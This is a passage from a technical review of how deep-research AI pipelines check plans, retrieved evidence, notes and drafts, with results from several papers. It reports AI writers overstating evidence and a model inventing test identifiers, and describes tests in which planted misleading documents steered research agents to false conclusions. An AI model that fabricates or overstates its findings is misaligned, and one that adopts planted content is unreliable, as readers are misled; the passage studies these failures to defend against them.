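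A stopping rule also needs to allow for questions that have no answer. Otherwise, an agent will search until its budget runs out and then write an answer anyway. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) describes a rule that stops the agent when the evidence is sufficient or when it cannot answer the question reliably within the allowed number of rounds. If the question about Germany ended the second way, the report could state that the agent found no evidence of a change in payment.

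### A plan check built for safety

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, built DeepResearchGuard, which checks the user's request, the plan, the retrieved sources and the finished report. Its main purpose is to stop harmful content, but the plan check also looks for ordinary planning errors. It sorts faults into three levels of severity:

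| Severity | Faults in the plan | Response |
|---|---|---|
| High | Breaks safety policy, departs from the user's instructions, or contains invented facts or sources | Stop, or ask for a new plan |
| Medium | Contains a logical error, or skips or overloads steps in a long chain of reasoning | A model edits the plan |
| Low | Has too many or too few steps, or describes them vaguely | A model edits the plan |

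If the model's confidence in its verdict is too low, the system asks the user to decide.

The published instructions for this check include places for the plan, similar past cases and risk factors, but no specific place for the user's question. Unless the model receives the question some other way, it would be hard to tell whether a plan departs from that question. The instructions also limit a revised plan to five steps and tell the model to merge related steps, so a condition that had its own step may become a minor detail in another step.

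Across five models, the plan check caught 85% to 90% of faulty plans. Four of the models wrongly flagged between 16% and 33% of sound plans, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 58%. The published scores imply that most of the plans in the test were faulty. If only one in ten plans were faulty, about 37% of GPT-4o's flags would be correct, and about 14% of Gemini's. A false alarm can lead a model to rewrite a sound plan.

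Huang, Zou and colleagues also added the checks one at a time to a pipeline running on o4-mini. The defense success rate, their measure of how well the system handles unsafe content, was 32.4% with no checks. It rose to 45.1% with the check on the user's request, 48.4% when the plan check was added, and 53.7% with all four checks. The plan check also raised the reports' depth scores more than the other checks did. A language model gave those scores. The model was asked to rate citations on source quality and clarity of attribution, but not to check each claim against its source, so the experiment provides little evidence about citation fidelity.

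### How the plan can expose the missing age limit

In the original stroke example, the user asked how well the drug prevents strokes. A plan might turn this into the single task of finding out how much the drug reduces strokes. The note "the drug cuts strokes by 20%" completes that task, and a verifier comparing the note with the plan would have no reason to reject it.

Suppose the plan also includes the question "in which patients?" and requires each note to answer it in a separate field. If the research agent leaves the field empty, a simple rule can detect that. If it writes "adults", a model can compare that word with "patients over 65" in the source. The separate field turns an omission into a blank or a wrong entry. In tests by Fox and colleagues on medical notes, models were much better at detecting wrong content than missing content.

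The field can also help keep the draft accurate. If the writer drops the age limit, a verifier can find the omission by comparing the sentence with the field, without guessing which conditions matter. This works only if the pipeline passes the field to both the writer and the verifier that checks the draft.

The stroke example is invented and nobody has tested this approach on it, but it follows the same principle as VERIMAP and *Don't Stop Early*, which is that the plan states what a complete result must contain. The approach depends on the planner anticipating the right questions. Asking which patients a medical trial studied is obvious, but a planner could more easily forget to ask whether they were also taking another drug, and the plan would then have no field for that condition.

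### Good plans that lead the wrong way

A plan can cover every condition and still start the research in the wrong place. Even with such a plan, the agent in the snooker run could have settled on one match too soon, and detecting that mistake takes evidence. *FALCA* (2026) uses a falsifier agent, which searches for evidence against a proposed answer before looking for supporting evidence. The falsifier also checks whether the answer is of the type the user asked for and whether the search has been too narrow, and it can recommend different searches. *FALCA* keeps an answer only if sources directly support the main conditions, even when the falsifier finds nothing against it. This check can't run until the research has produced a candidate answer.

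Verifiers also have trouble judging a plan's direction because there is rarely one correct plan. *Idea2Plan* (2025), a study of plans for scientific research, points out that one idea can lead to several equally reasonable plans, with different datasets or measures. Its rubrics therefore check whether a plan addresses the main design choices and leave room for different decisions. This is fair to unusual plans, but a plan can score well even if it makes those choices badly.

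Some rubrics also give credit for presentation. In *PaperGym* (2026), a model judges which of two scientific research plans is clearer, more feasible and better structured, alongside criteria such as expected impact. But a well-organized outline can look feasible while leaving out half of the question. The judge in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) must first list a plan's weaknesses for the specific research scenario, then explain its reasoning on each criterion separately. This should make gaps in a tidy plan easier to notice, provided the criteria come from the question and not from a general idea of a good plan.

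## Checking retrieved evidence and research notes

A plan that includes the question "in which patients?" helps only if the research agent finds the right page and reports it correctly. For the stroke trial's result to reach the research notes, a search engine has to return the page and the agent has to pick it. Software then converts the page to text, a model extracts the result, and the agent writes the note. The agent can miss the page in the first two steps, and any later step can drop the age limit.

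Checks on search results are usually light. In VeriTrace, a small model reads the title and snippet of each result and discards only those that are clearly off-topic or duplicates. In one configuration, this left about 148 of 580 results per question to read. Keeping doubtful results makes sense because no later check of the notes can reveal that a discarded result mattered.

The stricter checks happen after an agent has extracted information. PTAH checks all the notes for a section at once, VeriTrace checks each finding against a quotation, and PANINI-DR checks the answer to each sub-question.

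### PTAH checks the notes for a whole section

In PTAH, a separate research agent works on each section of the plan. It produces a package with its findings, the evidence for each claim, figures, tables, references and instructions for the writer. Code checks the package's format and whether every cited address exactly matches the address of a page that the agent retrieved in its searches and opened.

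A language model then compares the findings with the retrieved content and judges whether the agent searched thoroughly enough. The criteria in *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* also include coverage of the section's goals and agreement between numbers and references. If the package fails, the research agent revises it or searches for more evidence. The research stage takes an average of 459 seconds with the standard verifier and 1,408 seconds with DeepSeek-R1, which sends more packages back. The paper gives no limit on the number of rounds, but a working system needs one because a strict verifier could keep rejecting a package when the missing evidence does not exist.

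The check is weak because the model compares the findings with summaries of the sources. PTAH's search tool converts each page to text, has Qwen3-32B summarize it, and returns only the summary. Suppose the summary of the stroke trial omits the age limit and reads "the drug reduced strokes by a fifth". A verifier that works from this summary will pass the note "the drug cuts strokes by 20%" because the two agree. Qwen3-32B is also the research agent and the verifier, so it may overlook the age limit in all three roles. PTAH already has the full text before it makes the summary, so giving the verifier the relevant passage would require no extra download.

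On DeepResearch Bench, PTAH's finished reports had a citation accuracy of 87.5% and about ten supported citations each. According to the paper, most of the errors were minor mismatches between a claim and its source. Summaries that omit details could cause such mismatches, but the paper does not trace where the errors began.

### VeriTrace requires a quotation for every finding

Each search task in VeriTrace has criteria for what it should find, such as the percentage reduction in strokes. A model called the reader reads each page and, for every criterion, either reports a gap or returns a one-sentence answer, the page's address and a verbatim quotation of 200 to 500 characters. For a table, it must quote the complete row and the column headers. A finding enters the notes only if it has a quotation that supports it.

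In the stroke example, the minimum length means the reader has to quote more than "cut strokes from 5.0% to 4.0%", which is only about 30 characters. The longer quotation may well include the age limit, unless the limit is elsewhere on the page.

A second model, the evidence verifier, receives the search goal, the criterion, the answer and the quotation. If the quotation does not support the answer, the verifier corrects the answer or flags it as a hallucination. It could restore "among patients over 65" if those words are in the quotation, but not if the reader left them out of the quotation, because the verifier does not receive the page. Correcting the answer directly is quicker than asking the reader to try again, but *VeriTrace* describes no check on the correction. In the cardiology study, a similar step made some correct claims wrong.

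It is also unclear whether code searches the page for the quotation. The reader is instructed to report only what it can quote, and the paper describes the reader as performing the check. A string search would be easy to add.

A criterion stays open until a finding satisfies it, and the planner can order another search. The planner has three attempts per question before it must change its approach or reorganize the questions. After 70 minutes, VeriTrace stops accepting searches, deletes any question that still has no findings, and writes the report from what remains. The user always gets a report, but it may not mention that part of their question went unanswered.

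VeriTrace's citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench was 68% with one set of Qwen models and 73% with DeepSeek models. These results do not show that PTAH's check works better, because VeriTrace's reports averaged 134 and 236 supported citations, compared with PTAH's ten, and PTAH's evaluation replaced the benchmark's usual judge. The experiments that removed parts of VeriTrace all kept the quotation rule, so they do not show how much that rule helps.

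### PANINI-DR also asks whether another answer could fit

*PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions and does not write reports, but a research pipeline could use its method to check notes. Its planner divides a question into smaller ones and leaves a blank for each answer. To find out how old the US president's wife was when the Camp David Accords were signed, the system needs the signing date, the president, his wife and her date of birth. Each blank comes with the expected type of answer, such as a date, and a statement that the answer must make true.

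The research agent proposes an answer and attaches passages as evidence. Code checks that the answer has the right type and that the citations are valid. It also checks that each connection the answer depends on, such as a film's link to its editor, has a passage attached, but it skips this check for the agent's first quick search. A verifier model then receives the smaller question, the proposed answer, the facts established so far, the agent's note and the passages. The answer passes only if the verifier judges that the passages both support it and distinguish it from plausible alternatives.

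In one run, the system had to identify a short film from clues about the people who made it. The agent first gave the editor's surname, Georgopoulos, which the verifier rejected as too ambiguous. The agent then found credits with his full name, and the verifier accepted it. Later, the agent proposed the film's title, *Brazuca*, three times. A code check rejected the first proposal because one credit had no passage attached. The verifier rejected the second because the passages did not connect the film to another one its editor had worked on. It accepted the third, which included that evidence. The title was correct in all three proposals, so the checks improved only the evidence for it.

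The stroke example is harder for this design. If the blank is for the percentage reduction in strokes, "20%" has the right type and the trial supports it, so the age limit is kept only if the plan also includes a question about the patients.

### When an answer keeps failing

PANINI-DR allows five retries per assignment, shared between the fixed checks and the verifier. After that, it can admit the answer with a warning, provided the type and citations are valid. Later searches and calculations can use this answer, but the summaries that the coordinating agent receives do not show the warning. Turali and colleagues tested different limits on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents:

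| Retries allowed | Questions answered correctly | Findings admitted with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3% | 128 of 773 |
| 2 | 72.0% | 27 of 636 |
| 5 | 73.3% | 2 of 666 |
| 10 | 66.0% | 0 of 673 |

More retries removed the warnings but did not steadily improve the answers. The difference between two and five retries could easily be due to chance, and the drop at ten may be partly due to chance too.

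With five retries, the verifier accepted 101 proposals after rejecting an earlier one. Of these, 40 had a new answer, 37 had an earlier answer with different citations, and 24 had an earlier answer with the same citations. In those 24 cases, the agent may have changed its note or other facts may have become available, but the verifier may also have judged the same evidence differently.

A rejected answer can still be right. If the research ends without an accepted final answer, PANINI-DR makes one more model call to answer from the evidence collected so far. On BrowseComp-Plus, it correctly answered 40 of the 60 questions that needed this call and 70 of the other 90. The 60 questions may have been harder, so the gap does not measure the verifier's judgment alone. A pipeline should keep rejected notes and the reasons for rejection, since some notes will need only better evidence.

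### What the notes have to store

Later checks can only use what the research stage has kept. For the stroke finding, the record should contain at least the following:

| Stored item | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Verbatim passage | Comparing a claim with the source, not just with an agent's account of it |
| Address | Confirming that the run opened the page, and finding the page again |
| Time of access | Recognizing that the page may have changed since the agent read it |
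| Link from claim to passage | Checking the right evidence and spotting a misattribution |
| Inputs and steps of a calculation | Confirming a figure that appears on no page, such as the 20% |

VeriTrace stores the quotation, a summary, the criterion, the page's address and the search task, but not the time of access. If the trial's page changed after the run, a reviewer could not tell whether the agent had misread it or read an earlier version. A saved copy of the page would settle this and let a verifier look for an age limit outside the quoted passage.

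Hirsch and colleagues gave their annotators research notes that each had their own numbered references, so reference 3 in one note could be a different page from reference 3 in another. A writer that combines the notes could easily confuse these references. The wrong citation would still lead to a real page that the pipeline had opened, so an address check would pass it. VeriTrace prevents this by converting the numbers from each page into a single numbering for the whole run.

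Calculations need their own record because the result may not appear in any source. In the Camp David example, PANINI-DR calculated the answer, 51, from two dates. Turali and colleagues measured how often the system gave a correct answer that they could recover from its saved evidence. On FRAMES, a set of questions that combine facts from several articles, text matching alone recovered a correct answer for 66.1% of questions. Repeating the saved calculations as well raised this to 72.3%.

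### The auditability standard

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for how easily a reviewer can check a research agent's claims. Verifying a claim should take much less effort than producing it, and should require only the output, the cited sources and a stored record of how they connect. A system fails this standard if the reviewer has to repeat experiments or piece together the reasoning from logs.

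The stored record is a graph. Each source has an identifier, an address, an excerpt and a timestamp, and each claim has its wording and its place in the report. Reasoning steps connect the sources to the claims, and each step is labeled with the type of inference and the model that made it. Links between these items can be labeled "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite", and a supporting link also has a strength from 0 to 1. The standard has four measures.

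Provenance coverage is the share of claims *C* with a complete path $\pi(c)$ back to their sources:

$$PCov = \frac{|\{c \in C : \pi(c)\ \text{is complete}\}|}{|C|}$$

Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose source supports the claim. Here *P* is the set of pairs of a claim *c* and a source *s* that it cites, $v(c,s)$ is the strength of support, and $\tau$ is a threshold chosen for the field:

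$$PSnd = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(c,s)\in P}\mathbb{1}\left[v(c,s) > \tau\right]$$

This is close to citation accuracy. The stroke sentence would count toward coverage if the record linked it to the trial, but it should fail on soundness because it leaves out the age limit.

Contradiction transparency is the share of contradictions between the retrieved sources, *K*, that the system detects and reports, *D*:

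$$CTran = \frac{|D|}{|K|}$$

Audit effort is the average time that an expert needs to verify a claim, where $T_c$ is the number of minutes for claim *c*:

$$AEff = \frac{1}{|C_{\text{sample}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{sample}}}T_c$$

Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources behind a claim as a cheap substitute for timing experts.

Contradiction transparency may be the hardest to measure, because someone has to find all the contradictions first. One VeriTrace run collected 103 sources, which makes 5,253 possible pairs. The measure also misses contradictions with sources the system never retrieved.

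Rasheed and colleagues argue that a system should check claims while it combines its evidence, and keep unverified claims out of later work. A failed check would lead to more searching, a revision or a decision by a person. Their reasons are that a later review can't recover reasoning that nobody recorded, and that it comes too late to stop errors from building up. The first reason supports recording the reasoning early, but a pipeline that did so could still leave the checking until the end. The second is a better argument for checking between stages, though its strength depends on how often errors spread.

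The standard comes from a position paper by Rasheed and colleagues, who illustrate it with a worked example, not a test on a working system. In the example, an opaque design scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for contradiction transparency, while a transparent one scores 1 on all three. They built the example to show this contrast, so the scores are not evidence that recording or checking claims this way would improve real reports.

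### Unreliable sources that support the claim

If an advertisement claims that the stroke drug halves the risk at any age, a note that quotes the advertisement accurately would pass every check of whether the source supports the note.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested this weakness by using documents written to support false conclusions. The tests covered Gemini Deep Research and two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each run with three language models. How often reports adopted the false conclusion depended on the system, the stage at which the document entered, and how authoritative the document seemed. Adding more misleading documents made little difference, so one convincing page may be enough. Checks before and after the research made false conclusions less common but did not eliminate them. The paper therefore recommends checking evidence both when it enters the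 notes and when the system writes its conclusions.

VeriTrace addresses the problem by scoring sources with the CRAAP test, a checklist that librarians use to teach students to evaluate sources. The reader scores each page from 1 to 5 on currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. The last three make up a credibility score:

$$\text{credibility} = 0.40 \times \text{authority} + 0.35 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.25 \times \text{purpose}$$

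A press release from the drug's manufacturer might score 3 for authority, 3 for accuracy and 1 for purpose, which makes 2.5. If the pages found are relevant but their average credibility is below 3.5, the planner looks for the same fact in another type of source, such as a journal article. If that search also finds only weak sources, the planner relies on how many of them agree. That agreement could be misleading, because five news stories may all repeat the same press release.

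The score guides the search, but nothing in VeriTrace's description suggests that a low score keeps a finding out of the notes. The evidence record omits the score, so the writer cannot tell from the record which quotation came from an advertisement. Adding the score would be a simple improvement.

Secondary sources are a less obvious risk. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) looked at a small number of literature surveys written by Google's and OpenAI's research tools. Both tools tended to cite social media and relied mostly on review papers and summaries rather than the original research. A note can match a review article and still misstate the stroke trial if the article left out the trial's age limit.

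### Sources that disagree

Suppose a second, larger trial finds that the drug does not reduce strokes. Separate notes on the two trials could both pass, so the pipeline also needs to check the notes against each other. When VeriTrace finds a contradiction, it records the old claim, the new claim, which one it kept and why. The planner receives this record and can revise later questions that depended on the rejected claim. The quotations behind both claims stay in the evidence store.

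Keeping only one of two conflicting claims makes sense if the other is out of date. But when two trials disagree, the report should usually describe both. The paper's list of inputs to VeriTrace's section writer does not include the record of contradictions, so the writer may present one trial's result as settled.

In PANINI-DR, the verifier could reject an answer as ambiguous if the attached passages include a contrary trial. But the research agent chooses which passages to attach and could leave that trial out. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests agents on a similar problem, in which they must work out the correct answer from records while a misleading source offers a ready-made one. An agent may come across the records and still stop at the easier source. To catch this, a verifier needs access to the pages the agent opened but did not cite.

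Detecting a conflict also helps only if the pipeline acts on it. In the *Brazuca* run, one clue called for a film from 2016, but a cited page gave the film's release date as 19 January 2017. A separate check marked the year as unsupported but could not change the recorded findings.

### Evidence that nobody retrieved

If no agent searches for trials in younger patients, there are no notes on those trials to check. PANINI-DR shows this limit on MoNaCo benchmark questions whose answers are lists. On average, 69% of the items it listed were correct, the highest share among the eight systems tested, but it found only 46% of the items it should have. Its verifier records whether a list seems complete and what may be missing, but this does not by itself affect whether the list passes.

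Missing evidence explains only some of the wrong answers. When Turali and colleagues gave PANINI-DR's language model the relevant documents directly, it answered 93.3% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, compared with 73.3% for the full system. But in 17 of its 40 failures, the full system had already found all the relevant documents, and the model answered 14 of those 17 questions correctly when given the documents alone. On FRAMES and MoNaCo, supplying the documents made almost no difference, although the researchers had to shorten many of them.

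An agent can also wrongly conclude that evidence does not exist. In a VeriTrace run on how wealthy governments invest, the planner looked for the share of revenue from coal at which Norway's sovereign wealth fund excludes a company. It stopped searching after concluding that the fund published no numerical threshold. But the finished report gives a threshold of 30%, citing the fund's guidelines, which VeriTrace had already retrieved. The planner receives summaries of the findings without the quotations, which may be why it missed the figure. Before a pipeline accepts that no evidence exists, it should at least search the passages it has already stored.

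## Checking the draft and repairing it

Suppose a writer receives accurate notes on two different studies. In the first, the stroke drug cut strokes from 5.0% to 4.0% among 1,200 patients over 65. In the second, it caused no more bleeding than a placebo in 300 patients with diabetes. The writer combines the notes as "the drug prevents strokes without extra bleeding" and cites the stroke trial. This sentence merges results from two groups of patients and mentions neither group. "Prevents" is too strong for a fall of one percentage point, and the bleeding result has the wrong citation.

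Only a check on the draft can catch these errors, and many systems don't have one. *Wyvern* (2026) presents a system that verifies and revises the claims in its illustrated reports. It lists STORM, WebThinker and WikiAutoGen as earlier report-writing systems that do not verify claims.

### How often reports overstate their evidence

Singha Roy and colleagues call a common error of this kind "smoothing". A smoothed claim draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but the whole claim is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. Checking citations individually can miss this because one source may support the claim while another limits it.

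In their method, SmoothScore, a language model first extracts a report's main conclusions, keeping their stated confidence and scope. For each conclusion, two agents go through the full text of every document the report cites. A support agent collects passages in favor of the conclusion, and a skeptic agent looks for passages that contradict or limit it. A model then groups the passages by topic so that findings about the same point can be compared. A judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more counts as material smoothing, and 4 or more as severe.

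For example, one report concluded that generating images from tokens, much as a language model generates text, was more promising than building on the image generator Stable Diffusion. The support agent found a paper in which Emu3, a token-based model, beat a Stable Diffusion model in human ratings. The skeptic agent found a table in the same paper in which Emu3 scored lower on a benchmark.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. On the largest set, ResearcherBench, each system's reports contained between 404 and 445 conclusions:

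| System | No smoothing | Material smoothing (3 or more) | Severe smoothing (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 37.0% | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 37.0% | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 19.1% | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open research agent) | 18.1% | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 13.8% | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open research agent) | 12.0% | 61.3% | 7.1% |
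| Gemini Deep Research | 1.6% | 93.4% | 35.3% |

The other three sets gave similar results. On every set, material smoothing affected at least 22% of each system's conclusions, and at least 85% of Gemini's.

These rates may be too high. Two people scored 73 of the claims with the same rubric, and one of them confirmed only 62% of the claims that the judge had scored 3 or more. That person may also have found smoothing in claims that the judge passed, so the 62% alone is not enough to correct the table. The two people gave the same score to 58% of the claims, which suggests that the boundaries between scores are hard to draw. Still, judging errors alone are unlikely to explain the large gap between Gemini and GPT-5.6.

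The smoothed claims often followed one of three patterns. Some combined findings that nobody had tested together, such as a claim that combining three ways of speeding up a language model would keep even a very large one fast. Others extended a result beyond the conditions in which researchers had tested it, as the stroke sentence does without its age limit. Others presented an open question as settled. One report claimed that a technique for training on data from several institutions "fundamentally resolves" the differences between their data, when the evidence showed only that it can reduce the problem.

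Some of this starts before drafting, because an agent that never opens a page may not see its qualifications. GPT-5.6 Luna opened about a fifth of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. To test whether reading more would help, Singha Roy and colleagues had both models write their ResearcherBench reports again. They gave the models the full text of the pages they had cited, instructions to match each claim's strength to its evidence, or both:

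| What the writer received | Material smoothing, GPT-5.6 Luna | Material smoothing, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The instructions worked best when the writer also had the text that contained the qualifications, which is a good reason to give the writer the original passages along with the notes. Reports written with both the instructions and that text were 30% to 40% longer than the originals and contained only slightly fewer conclusions, so the improvement did not come from leaving things out.

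### Comparing the draft with the notes or with the sources

In PTAH's writing stage, the verifier checks whether the commands that insert images have correct syntax and whether the report agrees with the research findings. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* describes no comparison between the draft and the original pages at this stage. The system then revises each section for clarity, coverage of the evidence and citation fidelity, edits the images, revises the whole report for consistency, and turns it into a web page. These refinements take 243 seconds on average, twice as long as writing the first version. Without them, PTAH's overall score on DeepResearch Bench falls from 45.2 to 42.1, but the paper does not report their effect on citation accuracy.

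Comparing the draft with the notes is cheap because the notes are short and the pipeline already has them. It also makes errors easy to trace, since a conflict with the notes must have arisen during drafting. But a draft that repeats an error in the notes will pass. Comparing the draft with both the notes and the source would show where the error began:

| Draft matches the notes | Draft matches the source | Likely explanation |
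|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No error in the wording |
| No | No | The writer introduced an error |
| Yes | No | The notes are wrong, so other sentences based on them may be too |
| No | Yes | The notes are wrong or incomplete, and the writer used the source or its own memory |

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes errors that survived a check because it relied on a secondary record. Loi had run 26 tests of how language models rate political arguments attributed to different sources, and used Claude models to help write the paper. A Sonnet model's draft of the appendix on these tests gave the wrong number of tests and invented identifiers for some of them. Loi had an Opus model redraft the appendix, then checked the new draft against derived documents, including the project's lab book. An earlier version of the paper described the new appendix as correct and recommended using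 a stronger model for such work.

In October 2026, Loi had two AI assistants separately extract the data from the raw test logs. The comparison led to nine corrections to the appendix and a related section. The paper had named the wrong Claude model as the one tested. It had stated that each rating started from a fresh context, but in 24 of the 26 tests the context included the model's earlier ratings. One quotation combined sentences from two different logs. A table gave a range of 0.16 where the main text gave 0.07, so a careful reader could have found an error from the paper alone.

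Some of the corrections concern how Loi interpreted the results, so the lab book may not have been the source of all nine. The main problem was that basic facts were still wrong after using a stronger writer and checking against a summary. Loi concludes that "changing the assistant cannot substitute for changing the evidential basis of verification." In a research pipeline, at least one check therefore has to go back to the page the agent read.

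### When to attach citations

A writing agent can attach citations as it drafts, or a separate agent can add them afterwards. In *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026), the writing agent inserts a token that identifies the note supporting a statement. When it corrects a chapter, it has to resubmit the text with these tokens in place. Software can then trace each citation to a specific note.

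Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a research feature that uses several Claude agents. According to ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude*, which summarizes Anthropic's design, a lead agent combines the findings of several search agents. A separate CitationAgent then reads the documents and the report to decide where citations belong, so the writer can concentrate on the text. This step can also act as a check, because if the CitationAgent finds no source for a claim, the claim probably needs to be researched further or deleted.

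The drawback is that a source found after a claim is written may support the claim without having been its basis. Suppose the writer's claim that the drug cuts strokes by 20% in patients over 65 comes from its training data. The citation agent then finds the trial in the collected pages and cites it. The trial supports the claim, but readers will wrongly assume that the writer based the claim on it.

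This matters most when the evidence is mixed. An agent looking for a source for an existing sentence can stop at the first page that supports it, even if the pipeline has also retrieved a larger trial that found no benefit. Readers also can't tell from the citation whether the writer considered the larger trial. If a journal later retracts the cited trial, nobody will know whether the claim depended on it.

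Attaching citations during drafting makes it more likely that each claim comes from its cited source, but a model can still write a sentence from memory and add the token of the closest note. Onweller and colleagues warn that trusting models to cite their own work accurately risks bias. Whichever method a pipeline uses, it still needs to compare each claim with the cited passage.

Little public evidence shows how much tools for attaching citations help. Endex, which makes an AI agent for financial firms, reports in Anthropic's announcement of a citation feature for developers that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0%. This is a customer testimonial, and the figure doesn't separate wrong sources from badly formatted ones.

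### Limiting what the writer can change

Another approach is to settle the facts before the writer starts. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, do this with a method called claim-locked reporting, which they designed for statistical results. It has five steps:

1. A program turns the results into a list of claims. Each claim has a standard wording, links to its evidence, its numbers, the direction of any effect, and a limit on how strongly the report may state it.
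2. An auditor checks each claim for known risks, such as an effect that disappears after adjusting for another variable.
3. A controller applies the auditor's findings. It can lower the permitted strength of a claim or exclude the claim, but cannot raise its strength.
4. Fixed code writes the numbers and tables directly from the evidence.
5. A language model writes short connecting paragraphs and receives instructions about what it must not claim.

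In one of the paper's examples, a brain-imaging study found 10,041 connections that differed between people with and without obesity. After adjustment for body mass index, only eight remained. A writer free to choose might report only the first number. The locked claim contains both numbers, and the controller forbids phrases such as "independent obesity effect".

The main experiments measured whether repeated runs on the same evidence produced the same numbers. Fan and colleagues compared their method, claim-locked reporting, with a template in which a language model chose the numbers and fixed code inserted them. Claim-locked reporting raised the overlap between runs by 37.4 percentage points for brain-imaging reports and by 20.5 points for summaries of clinical trials. However, a system that made the same mistake every time would also score perfectly on this measure. Reviewers who did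 not know which method produced each text also checked samples, and their judgments supported the finding that locked claims better preserved the direction of effects.

In a research pipeline, the stroke finding could become a locked claim with the figures 5.0% and 4.0%, the age limit and the number of patients. The writer could not drop the age limit from the claim, but it could still add a connecting sentence such as "this makes the drug a good choice for most adults", so the connecting text needs its own check. The larger obstacle is that Fan and colleagues start from statistics that someone has already calculated and structured. A pipeline that works from web pages must first extract the statistics correctly, because locking a false claim would only make the error more consistent.

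### Choosing a repair

When a check flags a claim, the right repair depends on what is wrong:

| What the evidence shows | Repair |
|---|---|
| The source supports the claim after all | Accept it and record why the flag was wrong |
| The source supports a narrower or less certain claim | Restore the missing condition or weaken the wording |
| Another retrieved page supports the claim | Cite that page |
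| No retrieved page supports the claim, but the report needs it | Search again |
| Further searching finds no support | Delete the claim or state that the evidence is missing |

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three automatic repairs on 916 answers that a trained detector had flagged. The answers came from RAGTruth, a collection of text that language models wrote from supplied sources, with unsupported passages marked by human annotators. A verifier split each answer into claims and sent those that seemed unsupported for repair.

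The simplest repair deleted each of these claims. Another replaced it with a piece of the source text, or deleted it if no suitable piece passed a check. The most flexible had a language model rewrite the claim and used replacement or deletion if the rewrite failed the check. Three language models then judged whether the repaired answers still contained unsupported content:

| Repair | Claims kept | Judged faulty by Qwen | Judged faulty by Llama | Judged faulty by Gemma |
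|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

Deletion removed the most errors but also the most content. One claim was that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both, while rewriting kept the prison term. Replacement could also lose content. In a restaurant summary, the software replaced a claim about the atmosphere with a complaint about the menu, and the study's measure still counted this as content kept.

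The three judges ranked the repairs in the same order but disagreed widely on how well they worked. All three also found errors in most of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Nobody measured whether the repaired answers were useful. A pipeline judged only on reducing errors would do best by deleting everything, so the evaluation must also measure how much useful content remains.

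False alarms make automatic repair riskier. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 2,584 of the verifier's flagged claims to the human annotations, and only 40% of these overlapped with a passage that annotators had marked as unsupported. The repairs changed 83.5% of the 176 answers that annotators had marked as clean. When the repair was deletion, these altered answers lost an average of 2.7 claims each. The annotators may have missed some errors, but flagged claims need to be checked again before they are deleted. The answers were much simpler than research reports, which combine many sources.

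Models revise reports better when they have evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 to revise their own reports without searching the web. With no additional material, their scores on expert-written criteria rose by 0.4 and 1.1 points, and neither gain was statistically significant. With the full cited documents, they rose by 4.1 and 9.7 points. The passages that SmoothScore had collected worked about as well or better (4.4 and 12.0 points) and were only a tenth to a fifth as long. The criteria measured the overall quality of the reports, so these gains do not show how many overstated claims the models corrected. A checker that flags a claim should also send the writer the passages it based the flag on.

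### What revision can damage

Repair can also break parts of a report that were correct. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five research agents on revising their own reports after simulated user feedback. Content feedback pointed out one missing or incomplete item, while format feedback asked for changes such as more bullet points. The agents usually made the requested change more than 90% of the time.

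To measure damage, a language model compared each report with a list of things it should cover. The break rate is the share of items that the old report covered at least partly and that the new one covered less well. The last column shows the change in the share of cited claims that their sources supported, averaged over three sets of questions:

| Agent | Break rate after content feedback | Break rate after format feedback | Change in supported citations after content feedback |
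|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 29.7% | 14.8% | −14.5 points |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 34.3% | 27.8% | −19.5 points |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 38.6% | 23.9% | −6.9 points |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 31.5% | 23.2% | No citations |
| DR Tulu | 23.5% | 14.0% | −4.8 points |

Even a request to change the formatting damaged between a seventh and more than a quarter of the content the reports had covered. Simply asking an agent to reflect on its report and revise it did less damage but could still ruin the citations. After this request, Perplexity's agent returned a report with no citations 68% of the time.

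Some of the breaks may come from the judge scoring the same text differently on two occasions. But one agent had a break rate of only 8.5% after being asked to reflect, so inconsistent judging is unlikely to explain rates of 30%. The models are old, and newer ones may edit more carefully. The feedback also asked for missing content or a different format, not the correction of a false claim, and a narrow correction might do less damage.

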